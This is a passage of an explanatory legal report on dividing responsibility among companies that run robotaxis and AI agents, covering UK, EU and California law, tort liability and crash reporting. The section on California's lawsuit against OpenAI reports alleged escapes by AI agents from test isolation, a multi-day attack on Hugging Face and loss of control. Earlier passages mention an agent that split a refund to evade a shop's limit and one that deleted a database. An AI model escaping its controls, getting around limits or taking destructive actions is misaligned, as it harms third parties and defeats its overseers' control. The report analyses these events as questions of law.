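The two main safety roles do not yet exist in practice. Part 1 of the Act, which contains them, was not yet in force in the official text of June 2026, and the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027. The passenger permits became available on 15 May 2026, but without the civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules, according to *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology laws. Another entry, *Sections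 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, records that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software since January.

Until Part 1 starts, the permit has to define more of each company's responsibilities. Under *Automated passenger service permits*, permit holders and their partners in the pilot period will have duties that include updating software, maintaining vehicles and responding to problems. The Vehicle Certification Agency will use an older law, from 2018, to assess whether a car can drive itself. If Uber held the permit and Wayve applied for the assessment, both could have these duties, and the permit's conditions would need to specify which company does what. This is untested in London, where Popa reported in early September that no operator had completed even the first stage of the process.

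The Act also leaves much of the detail to regulations. In a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials asked for views on several matters that will determine how much the roles are worth:

- how a company should prove that it has the money to update its software for the vehicle's whole life and to pay penalties
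- whether it is competent, which it might show through a documented safety management system
- when a software change is large enough to need a new authorisation
- how many vehicles one remote assistant may support at once
- what limits to place on an operator's use of contractors

The last question matters most for services that several companies run together. The department expects operators to contract out maintenance, data management and perhaps remote operations, while keeping ultimate legal responsibility. An operator that contracted out all three might have a licence and an office but nobody on its own staff who could inspect or move a car. The regulations could prevent this by requiring the operator to keep enough qualified staff to check its contractors' work and take it over if necessary.

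The financial test could also be weak or strong. The department suggests that a self-driving entity might rely partly on an overdraft or insurance instead of cash. This would help small companies enter the market, but a bank may withdraw an overdraft just when a company gets into trouble.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies according to their role in supplying or using an AI system. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most AI agents, has separate duties as a model provider.

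The furniture shop in the first section built its returns agent around another company's model and runs it under its own name, so it would be both the agent's provider and its deployer. Holding both roles would not matter much for refunds, because the Act's most demanding rules apply only to *high-risk* uses, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it suitably accurate and robust, and document it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Self-driving cars mostly fall outside these rules because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-approval law.

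Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. This happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification to it, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants would meet the last condition, and would then have a provider's duties for a product whose inner workings it had never seen.

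A 2026 amendment eases this problem. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the original provider must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

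The exception in Article 25 is fair to a supplier whose customer ignores a genuine warning. It could also tempt suppliers to exclude every high-risk use in their documents while advertising an agent that can do any office job. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. It would make sense to read the exception the same way.

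The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Suppliers therefore have a legal duty to agree with even a small provider on what they will disclose, which the standard terms in the previous section do not impose. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such contracts will produce enough cooperation for AI agents, whose tools often come from companies that are neither model providers nor system providers.

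The amending law gives companies more time to prepare than the Act first allowed. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law. A provider's high-risk duties therefore won't apply to the employer with the office agent until December 2027. Model providers' own duties began in August 2025.

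### California's two permits

Two California agencies issue permits for self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy the cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them. A robotaxi company needs approval from both before it can charge the public for driverless rides.

The DMV regulates the "manufacturer", which can be a company that fits self-driving technology to another company's car. The manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages and, for driverless cars, maintain a communication link with them. The UK would divide these duties between the self-driving entity and the operator. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. The commission focuses more on the service and requires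 a plan for protecting passengers in driverless cars.

This arrangement can make the vendor answerable to both agencies while another company sells the rides. Nuro, for example, obtained the commission's pilot permit for the service Uber will offer in its app. In Britain, Uber could hold the passenger permit itself and would then answer directly for how the service treats riders.

The local authority also has less power in California. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. Transport for London could block a similar permit by refusing consent and giving written reasons. The consent requirement gives a city more influence over the service, but a company must satisfy one more public body.

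### The case for one named company

Some people would go further than these laws and make a single company answerable for the whole system. They argue that outsiders need one company to deal with, that shared duties tend to go undone, and that the named company can use contracts to make the others do their part.

Outsiders need to know which company to contact first. A pedestrian who has had a near miss with a robotaxi cannot tell whether the software or the brakes were at fault. AI agents can be harder to trace because they may have no visible owner. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that the protocols that connect agents to other software can establish that an agent has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent to one or more identified legal persons.

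But a company can receive every complaint without being able to resolve them. A small fleet company might be unable to make its software vendor investigate, or lack the records to answer a regulator's questions. If it went bankrupt, outsiders would lose their only contact. The need for a known contact therefore justifies a public register and a duty to pass complaints on, but it does not justify making the named company responsible for everything.

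The worry about shared duties is also reasonable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are spread across so many companies that none sees the whole risk or answers for it. If a law makes one company responsible for a task, that company can't use the excuse that another was expected to do it.

A duty can also go unmet because the law gives it to the wrong company. Before the Colgan Air crash, Continental had the better training programme but no duty to share it with Colgan, the certificate holder. Similarly, a fleet company named by law as responsible might never hear that the same software had failed in another operator's cars. The vendor would know, but would have less reason to act if the regulator could punish only the fleet company.

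A company with few assets has even less incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a fleet company has £1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, so a safety measure that removed the risk for £100,000 would be worth buying. But the company can lose only its £1 million, so its expected loss is £10,000 a year, and it would save money by skipping the measure. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Insurance can correct it if the insurer charges more for unsafe operations, and so can a demanding test of financial standing. California's $5 million requirement would help in this example but would still leave most of the £50 million uncovered.

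How much a company can influence its suppliers through contracts depends on its bargaining power. Uber was a large enough customer to get a say in changes to Lucid's hardware, but the furniture shop has to accept the model developer's standard terms or do without the model. Naming the shop as the responsible company would not give it any more influence over the developer.

Even a large buyer can have trouble writing the right contract, because it cannot ask for a warning about a specific fault it doesn't know about. It can demand notice of all serious faults, but then the supplier decides which ones are serious. An indemnity from a supplier with little money may also be worthless.

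The case for naming one company as responsible is therefore strongest when that company already does most of the work and has plenty of money, as with a large vendor that operates its own robotaxis. The case is weak for a small business that deploys an agent, because it lacks both the knowledge and the bargaining power that the argument assumes.

### Responsibility by layer

The rival view is that each company should answer directly to the regulator for the part of the system it controls. For an AI agent, the model developer would answer for the model, the host for its filters and access controls, and the business for the agent's permissions. In a robotaxi service, the vendor would answer for the driving software, the carmaker for the brakes, and the fleet company for maintenance.

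Naming the responsible company in law has a major advantage over relying on contracts. Suppose 10,000 shops use a model that tends to ignore an instruction to stop. A regulator that can act only against the shops has to hope they will persuade the developer to fix it. A regulator with authority over the developer can require one fix that protects them all, even if each shop is a minor customer and some are nearly bankrupt. On efficiency, Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable at the model level than through separate safeguards in every agent.

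Dividing responsibility by layer also leaves every company with a reason to take care because, as in the proposal by Reed and colleagues, neither the developer nor the shop could excuse its own failure by blaming the other.

Some risks, however, belong to no single layer. When the new model in the previous section split a refund to get under the shop's limit, the payment system worked correctly, the shop's check did what its programmers intended, and the developer did not know about the limit. A law that listed each company's layer could let each of them say its own layer was in order.

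Supporters of the layered view can reply that the law can also assign the task of combining the parts. The UK comes close to this by making the self-driving entity responsible for the driving and giving the operator a general responsibility for problems during a journey, whatever their cause. This seems better than either extreme, because each company would have a direct duty for the part it controls, and one would also have to look for problems that arise between the parts.

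For a robotaxi, the operator is a sensible company to name because it follows every journey, provided the regulations require the vendor to tell the operator about known faults. For an AI agent, the best company to name is usually the one that combined the model with its tools, since it can test them together. If the furniture shop had bought a ready-made returns agent, the company to name would be the agent's supplier. The shop would still have to set its own refund limit and check that the agent could not get around it.

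## Who pays an injured person

Who pays a person injured in a robotaxi crash depends on personal injury law, which is much older than self-driving cars and varies between states and countries. The injured person has to find a company that is liable under that law and has the money to pay. Most of the compensation may come from a company that no regulator has named, and none from the company that answers to a regulator for the robotaxi's software.

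### One crash and four companies

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi on its way to collect a rider on a wet evening in California hits a pedestrian on a crossing. The pedestrian's medical bills and lost earnings come to $800,000, and a jury adds $400,000 for pain and suffering. Investigators find four problems. A recent update from the vendor had made the ADS slower to recognise people under umbrellas. An employee of the fleet company had sent the car out with a dirty camera. The ride-hailing app kept directing cars to a pickup point just beyond the crossing, despite residents' complaints. The brakes had left the carmaker's factory with a faulty seal, so the car stopped more slowly than it should have.

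*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The pedestrian has to show that a company owed a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused the injury. The vendor may have been negligent if it released the update without testing it in rain, and the app company if it ignored the complaints. Blycha and colleagues explain that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone foresaw exactly how it would happen. Any company that puts an ADS on the road can foresee that it might hit a pedestrian, so the vendor would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody could have predicted trouble with umbrellas.

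*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer chose and trained the employee carefully. The fleet company would therefore have to pay for the harm caused by the dirty camera. The app company normally would not, because a business is not usually liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. The pedestrian could try to show that the app company controlled the fleet company so closely that the fleet company was its agent.

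Robotaxis make vicarious liability less useful to injured people. When a taxi company's driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian, the driver's mistake is enough to make the employer pay. An automated driving system isn't an employee and cannot be negligent in law, so the pedestrian has to show that a company's carelessness or a defective product caused the mistake.

Under *strict product liability*, the maker or seller of a defective product is liable even if it took all reasonable care. The brake seal claim is the simplest of the four because the pedestrian only has to prove that the seal was faulty and contributed to the injury. A claim over the umbrella problem is harder because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and the pedestrian would probably need experts to compare the update with a safer design. The carmaker could also argue that the update did not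 exist when it sold the car.

A rider hurt in the same crash might also have to deal with the app's terms. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Uber on liability law, points out that Uber's riders give up their right to a jury trial and accept the "entire risk" of using the service, as far as the law allows.

### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the fleet company and 10% each to the carmaker and the app company. The fleet company's share is $360,000, but it has gone bankrupt and its insurance has lapsed. How much the pedestrian receives then depends on whether the state applies *joint and several liability*, under which an injured person can recover the whole loss from any liable company.

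| Rule | The pedestrian receives | Who bears the missing $360,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $840,000 | The pedestrian |
| Joint and several liability for everything | $1,200,000 | The other three companies |
| California's usual rule in negligence cases | $1,080,000 | The companies bear $240,000 and the pedestrian $120,000 |

California applies joint and several liability to financial losses such as medical bills, but each company pays only its own share for pain and suffering. The app company, with a tenth of the fault, could therefore have to pay the whole $800,000 and then pursue the others for their shares. This seems harsh on the app company, but limiting it to its own share would be harsher on the pedestrian, who did nothing wrong and had no say in which fleet company the app used. Airline passengers have similar protection under the Montreal Convention.

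In the Florida verdict against Tesla, the jury put the victims' compensation at about $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of that, because Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases. Under the older rule, the victims could have claimed the driver's share from Tesla too. According to Consumer Watchdog, a federal judge upheld the verdict in early 2026.

### The UK's insurer-first rule

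In Britain, the pedestrian could claim from the car's insurer without first working out which company was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in an accident that a self-driving vehicle causes while driving itself. The pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that any part was defective. The insurer can pay less if the pedestrian was partly to blame.

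After paying, the insurer can claim against whichever company would have been liable to the pedestrian, such as the vendor or the carmaker. If the fleet company knew about a safety-critical update and did not install it, the Act still requires the insurer to pay the pedestrian, but the insurer can recover the money from the fleet company if the policy provides for this.

The rule moves the technical dispute from the injured person to an insurer, which is better able to fight it. Unlike most injured people with no income, an insurer can hire software experts, wait several years for a judgment and use what it learns from one claim to handle the next.

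Its effect on safety is less certain, because the insurer will pursue the vendor only if it expects to recover more than it spends on the claim. Suppose it has paid the pedestrian £900,000. Suing the vendor would cost £300,000, with a 30% chance of recovering the full amount. The expected recovery is only £270,000, so the insurer does not sue and raises the fleet company's premium instead. The fleet company then pays for a software fault it could not have fixed. Access to the vendor's records would make the insurer's claim cheaper and more likely to succeed, so rules on sharing crash data affect who ultimately pays.

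The rule covers only vehicles the government has officially recognised as self-driving. That excludes the supervised cars Wayve and Uber run in London, so somebody hurt by one would rely on ordinary motor insurance. Few passengers are likely to know the difference. Researchers writing in Insurance Journal found that explanations of liability from companies and authorities were fragmented and full of legal jargon. They want the app to tell passengers before booking who insures the vehicle, the software and the ride.

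### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) instead extends strict liability to companies that make software. It replaces a 1985 law that left the status of software unclear. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, "product" now includes software, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write the rules into national law.

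The directive covers "economic operators", which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* defines to include makers of products and components, providers of related digital services, importers and distributors. A developer of AI software counts as a manufacturer. If several of these companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them.

If the umbrella crash happened in Munich and involved a car sold in 2027, the pedestrian could claim against both the carmaker and the vendor for the faulty update. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for another company's software updates if it authorised or consented to them. A carmaker with a contract like Lucid's, which requires it to keep the car open to Nuro's updates, would find it hard to deny consent.

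The pedestrian would also find it easier to prove a defect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When judging whether a product is defective, the court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

These rules mostly don't cover the fleet company or the app company. The pedestrian would need an ordinary negligence claim against the fleet company for cleaning a camera badly, because that is not the same as making a defective product. The directive can make an online platform liable for a defective product sold through it, but a ride-hailing app sells journeys rather than products.

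The largest gap in liability for AI agents is lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), in the French trade press, explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive protects only individuals and does not cover data they use for work. The furniture shop whose agent deleted its order database therefore could not claim under the directive, and the developer's cap of 12 months' fees would still limit what it could recover.

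### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Liability also affects how careful companies are before anyone gets hurt. A well-known argument in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That company will then pay for a precaution when it costs less than the harm it prevents. If someone else bears the cost, there will be either more accidents or more expensive ways of avoiding them.

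The argument is easiest to apply when either of two precautions would prevent the same crash. If the carmaker could prevent it with a $5 sensor cover and the fleet company with $500 of extra cleaning, the carmaker should bear the cost. In a robotaxi service, though, each company can often prevent something that the others cannot.

Suppose the vendor can test every update in simulated rain, the operator can inspect every camera before a shift, and the platform can remove dangerous pickup points. Each precaution works independently. The table gives the yearly figures, assuming the three companies have agreed to split all losses equally.

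| Company | Cost of its precaution | Reduction in expected losses | Its own saving, at a third | Worth it to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $30,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Operator | $25,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Platform | $10,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

All three precautions are worth buying. Together they cost $65,000 and prevent $225,000 of harm, for a net gain of $160,000. But under an equal split, each company receives only a third of the benefit of its own precaution. The operator would spend $25,000 to save itself $20,000, so it declines, even though the other two companies would save another $40,000. Without the operator's precaution, the net gain falls to $125,000, and people on the street suffer an extra $60,000 of expected harm each year.

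Holding liable only the party that prevents harm most cheaply would be worse here. That party is the platform, which prevents $4.50 of harm for every dollar it spends, compared with $4 for the vendor and $2.40 for the operator. Without suitable contracts with the platform, the vendor and operator would have no financial reason to act, and $180,000 of preventable harm would remain.

Contracts can solve the problem. Suppose the law makes the vendor liable to injured people for every loss, and the operator agrees to indemnify the vendor for crashes that result from skipped camera inspections. The operator would then bear the whole $60,000 if it skipped inspections, so it would spend $25,000 to do them. Alternatively, the vendor could pay the operator $40,000 a year to inspect the cameras. The operator would gain $15,000 after the cost of inspections, and the vendor would save $20,000 because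 it would otherwise bear the $60,000 itself. A similar contract with the platform would address the pickup points.

A negligence rule can produce the same result without a contract. Under a test associated with the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The operator's inspections cost $25,000 and prevent $60,000 of harm, so skipping them is negligent. If the operator has to pay for the resulting crashes, it will prefer to inspect the cameras.

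The two approaches differ in who pays for the accidents that remain. If expected losses were $300,000 before any precautions, $75,000 would remain after all three. Under a negligence rule, injured people bear that $75,000 themselves because the companies have all been careful. Under strict liability, the companies bear it and have to consider it when deciding how many cars to run. Injured people therefore have a strong reason to prefer strict liability, even where both rules lead to the same precautions.

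### Bankruptcy and hidden carelessness

These solutions can fail if the operator can't afford to pay damages, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the operator's $60,000 of expected harm comes from a 0.6% chance each year of a $10 million crash. With $2 million in assets and no insurance, its own expected loss is only $12,000, so it will skip the $25,000 inspections, whatever indemnity it has signed. The inspections would be worth buying only if it had at least about $4.2 million in assets.

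They also assume that somebody can find out what the operator did. If a camera that was dirty before the trip looks the same after a crash as one that got muddy on the road, the vendor may be unable to prove that the operator skipped the inspection. If the vendor can prove it only 40% of the time, the operator's expected cost falls from $60,000 to $24,000, just below the price of the inspections. In this example, the indemnity no longer gives the operator a financial reason to inspect once the chance of proof drops below about 42%.

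A time-stamped photograph of every camera at the start of each shift would cost very little and might raise the chance of proof to nearly 100%. Companies that rely on indemnities should therefore agree on what records to keep and let each other see them. The negligence rule depends on the same records, because a court cannot penalise carelessness it does not discover.

The vendor's conduct is harder to assess than the operator's. A photograph can show whether a camera was clean, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the vendor tested its software well enough in rain. This favours strict liability for the vendor, because a court would not have to judge its testing. The court would still have to decide whether the software was defective, which may involve much of the same evidence.

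### Settlements over self-driving crashes

Courts have had few chances to divide the cost of a self-driving crash among several companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the software and was running the test in a car made by Volvo. Consumer Watchdog describes claims that Uber's software had improperly disabled emergency braking and did not classify Herzberg in time. Uber settled with the family within two weeks, so no court ruled on product liability in the case or on how Uber and Volvo should share it.

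Tesla has also settled cases about Autopilot. In 2024 it settled, before trial, with the family of Walter Huang, who died when his car hit a motorway barrier in California. It settled confidentially over a 2019 crash in Gardena that killed two people. A settlement gets money to the family sooner but does not establish who was at fault. When several companies contribute to a settlement, the public normally does not learn how much each one paid. The companies in a service such as Uber, Lucid and Nuro's will therefore have little precedent to follow after a serious crash.

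### Air Canada's chatbot and AB 316

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to book a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

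British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. These small-claims findings do not bind other courts. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether a chatbot supplier should share the cost.

California has since banned the airline's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

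The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives the case for the law. Liability encourages companies to test and monitor their products, and they would have less reason to do so if they could blame the AI. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Air Canada, which had tried it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation or another company's fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The state assembly then approved it 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

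AB 316 would help the pedestrian in the umbrella crash only a little. The companies could not tell the jury that the ADS made its own decision and nobody was responsible, but they could still blame one another. The vendor could blame the dirty camera, the fleet company could blame the update, and both could blame the brakes. The pedestrian would still have to prove every part of the claim. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill makes cases no easier to prove.

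### Suing the vendor of a hiring tool

Derek Mobley's case tests whether the company that supplies an AI tool can be liable along with the business that uses it. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and has argued that the employers made the hiring decisions.

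On 12 July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a company that rejects applicants for employers may have to obey the same discrimination laws as the employers. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

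The case may not help much against the developer of a general-purpose model. Workday built its software for recruitment and knew how employers would use it, while a model developer might be two or three companies removed from the rejected applicant. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) identify this long chain of companies as one of the main differences between the two kinds of AI, because it makes responsibility harder to trace. They recommend that regulators examine the whole chain behind a particular use instead of concentrating on the model. In hiring, regulators would look at the employer, the maker of the screening tool and the model developer together.

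### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had developed the agents' models and was testing them itself, so it was both vendor and operator, and there was no customer to blame.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, among others:

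- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after removing safeguards that it builds into its public models
- in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources
- hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later
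- its assurances about isolated testing and constant oversight misled customers and the public

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets. California's complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

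OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The case is at its opening stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

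Unlike an ordinary injury claim, the state's suit does not seek damages for Hugging Face. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on *public nuisance* law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It asks the court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, such as one for every customer it found OpenAI had misled. Even so, orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

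Foreseeability is central to this case too. The complaint alleges that the attack was the predictable result of OpenAI's choices, rather than the act of a "rogue" AI. If the court agrees, other developers will find it harder to treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as bad luck. That would help people who bring their own claims, although they would still have to prove their losses.

### Uber's ballot measure

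A right to compensation is of little use to someone who cannot find a lawyer. Most injured people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer's hourly rate, so they agree to a *contingency fee*, a percentage of any compensation they recover. In late 2025 and early 2026, Uber backed a proposed amendment to California's constitution that would have limited these fees in all car accident cases, not just those involving Uber.

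The measure would make three main changes, according to the official summary (California Secretary of State, 2026). Accident victims would keep at least 75% of the money they recovered. They would face a heavier burden of proof for certain medical expenses and limits on how much of those expenses they could claim. The measure would also ban certain financial arrangements between lawyers and medical providers. It would not limit what defendants could pay their own lawyers.

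Uber presented the measure as consumer protection. It argued that some lawyers and doctors inflate medical bills to raise the value of claims, and that victims would keep more of their money if the law stopped this. Lower payouts would also reduce the cost of insurance, which affects fares. *Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026) reports that Vince Fong, a California congressman who supports limits on ride-hailing companies' liability, has said that required insurance accounts for about a third of a fare in California and nearly half in Los Angeles.

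Critics replied that the cap would leave many badly hurt people without a lawyer. In Consumer Watchdog's main example, a victim keeps $750,000 of a $1 million settlement, and the other $250,000 has to cover both the lawyer's fee and any medical bills that providers agreed to postpone until the case ended. If those bills come to $250,000, the lawyer earns nothing. With $50,000 of postponed bills, the fee would be $200,000, so the measure would have been hardest on people with the most expensive injuries.

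The critics' argument is especially strong for robotaxis. A lawyer might manage a simple rear-end collision case on a smaller fee, but proving that driving software is defective can take years of work and expensive experts. Consumer Watchdog noted that the measure defined an accident broadly enough to include claims over defective cars and software, so Uber would have been limiting claims against its robotaxi partners as well as claims over its human drivers. Supporters could fairly answer that high legal costs are also a problem and that victims lose a large part of their compensation to fees, but a cap on fees would not make the software evidence cheaper to obtain.

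The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, sponsored a rival measure. It would have classified ride-hailing companies as *common carriers*, like taxis and buses, which owe their passengers a higher duty of care. Both measures qualified for the November 2026 ballot, and the two sides spent more than $50 million on their campaigns, according to a news report on the California State Senate's website.

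Californians never voted on either measure because the two sides reached a deal, and both withdrew their proposals on 25 June 2026 as Senate Bill 623 became law. *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery* (Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues, 2026) describes a much narrower law, without Uber's cap on lawyers' fees. It applies to ride-hailing accidents from 1 January 2027. When a medical provider treats a victim in return for payment from the eventual settlement, the victim can recover the cost only up to the 70th percentile of local charges for similar care. Defendants can also investigate financial ties between lawyers and medical providers. In exchange, ride-hailing companies must meet stricter requirements, including on drivers' background checks.

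The new law may not apply to many robotaxi crashes. It regulates "transportation network companies", which California defines as services that connect passengers with drivers using their own cars. A robotaxi has no such driver, so lawyers may dispute whether the new limits on medical expenses cover a driverless trip booked through one of these companies' apps.

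## Who must report an incident

Insurers, courts and regulators can act on an accident only if somebody tells them what happened. When several companies run a service, reporting usually takes four steps, and a different company may handle each: noticing the event, recognising that it is reportable, telling the partners who need to know, and telling the authorities.

### How a report gets lost

Suppose a robotaxi booked through a ride-hailing app brakes hard for a plastic bag. A motorcyclist behind the robotaxi swerves, hits a parked van and breaks a leg. The robotaxi does not hit anything and drives on.

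If a robotaxi brakes hard and a motorcyclist falls without hitting it, the vendor may never notice the crash. Its software records the braking, but the car's sensors register no impact, and robotaxis brake hard for many good reasons. If a passenger sees the fall and complains through the platform's app, only the platform has an account that links the braking to the injury. The website Live in the Future points out that passengers remember the trip as an Uber ride, whichever company the regulator investigates, so such complaints are likely to go to the platform.

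The platform may not recognise that a passenger's complaint describes a reportable incident. A support worker who doesn't know the reporting rules might refund the fare and file the complaint under "uncomfortable ride". The vendor may miss the problem because a single hard stop looks harmless. It would have to compare many stops to see that its software keeps braking for litter.

If the support worker recognises the complaint as serious, somebody still has to send it to the vendor. Uber's monthly safety figures would not help, because partners send them to Uber. Finally, the vendor and the carmaker might each assume the other has told the authorities, or the vendor might file a report that describes the braking but leaves out the motorcyclist.

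A report about an AI agent can get lost in the same ways. The customer who received the wrong refund complains to the furniture shop, and the model developer may never see the conversation. The shop has no reason to think one odd refund is part of a pattern, and the developer can't detect one without receiving the complaints.

### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. It served its first order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and rideshare companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public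 roads if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. A similar but narrower rule covers driver-assistance systems.

| What happened in the crash | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
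| None of these, but property damage will probably exceed $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | The 15th of the following month |

The order defines a crash broadly enough to include the motorcyclist's. A car counts as involved if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. The order also defines "notice" broadly, so a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not checked the facts.

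However, the deadline runs from the day the reporting company itself receives notice. If the rider complained to the app company on 3 March and the app company told the vendor on 20 March, the vendor would have until 25 March to report. If the order did not apply to the app company, the regulator could learn of a broken leg 22 days after the complaint without anyone having violated the order.

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies must also update a five-day report if they later learn important information, for example that an injury was worse than they first believed.

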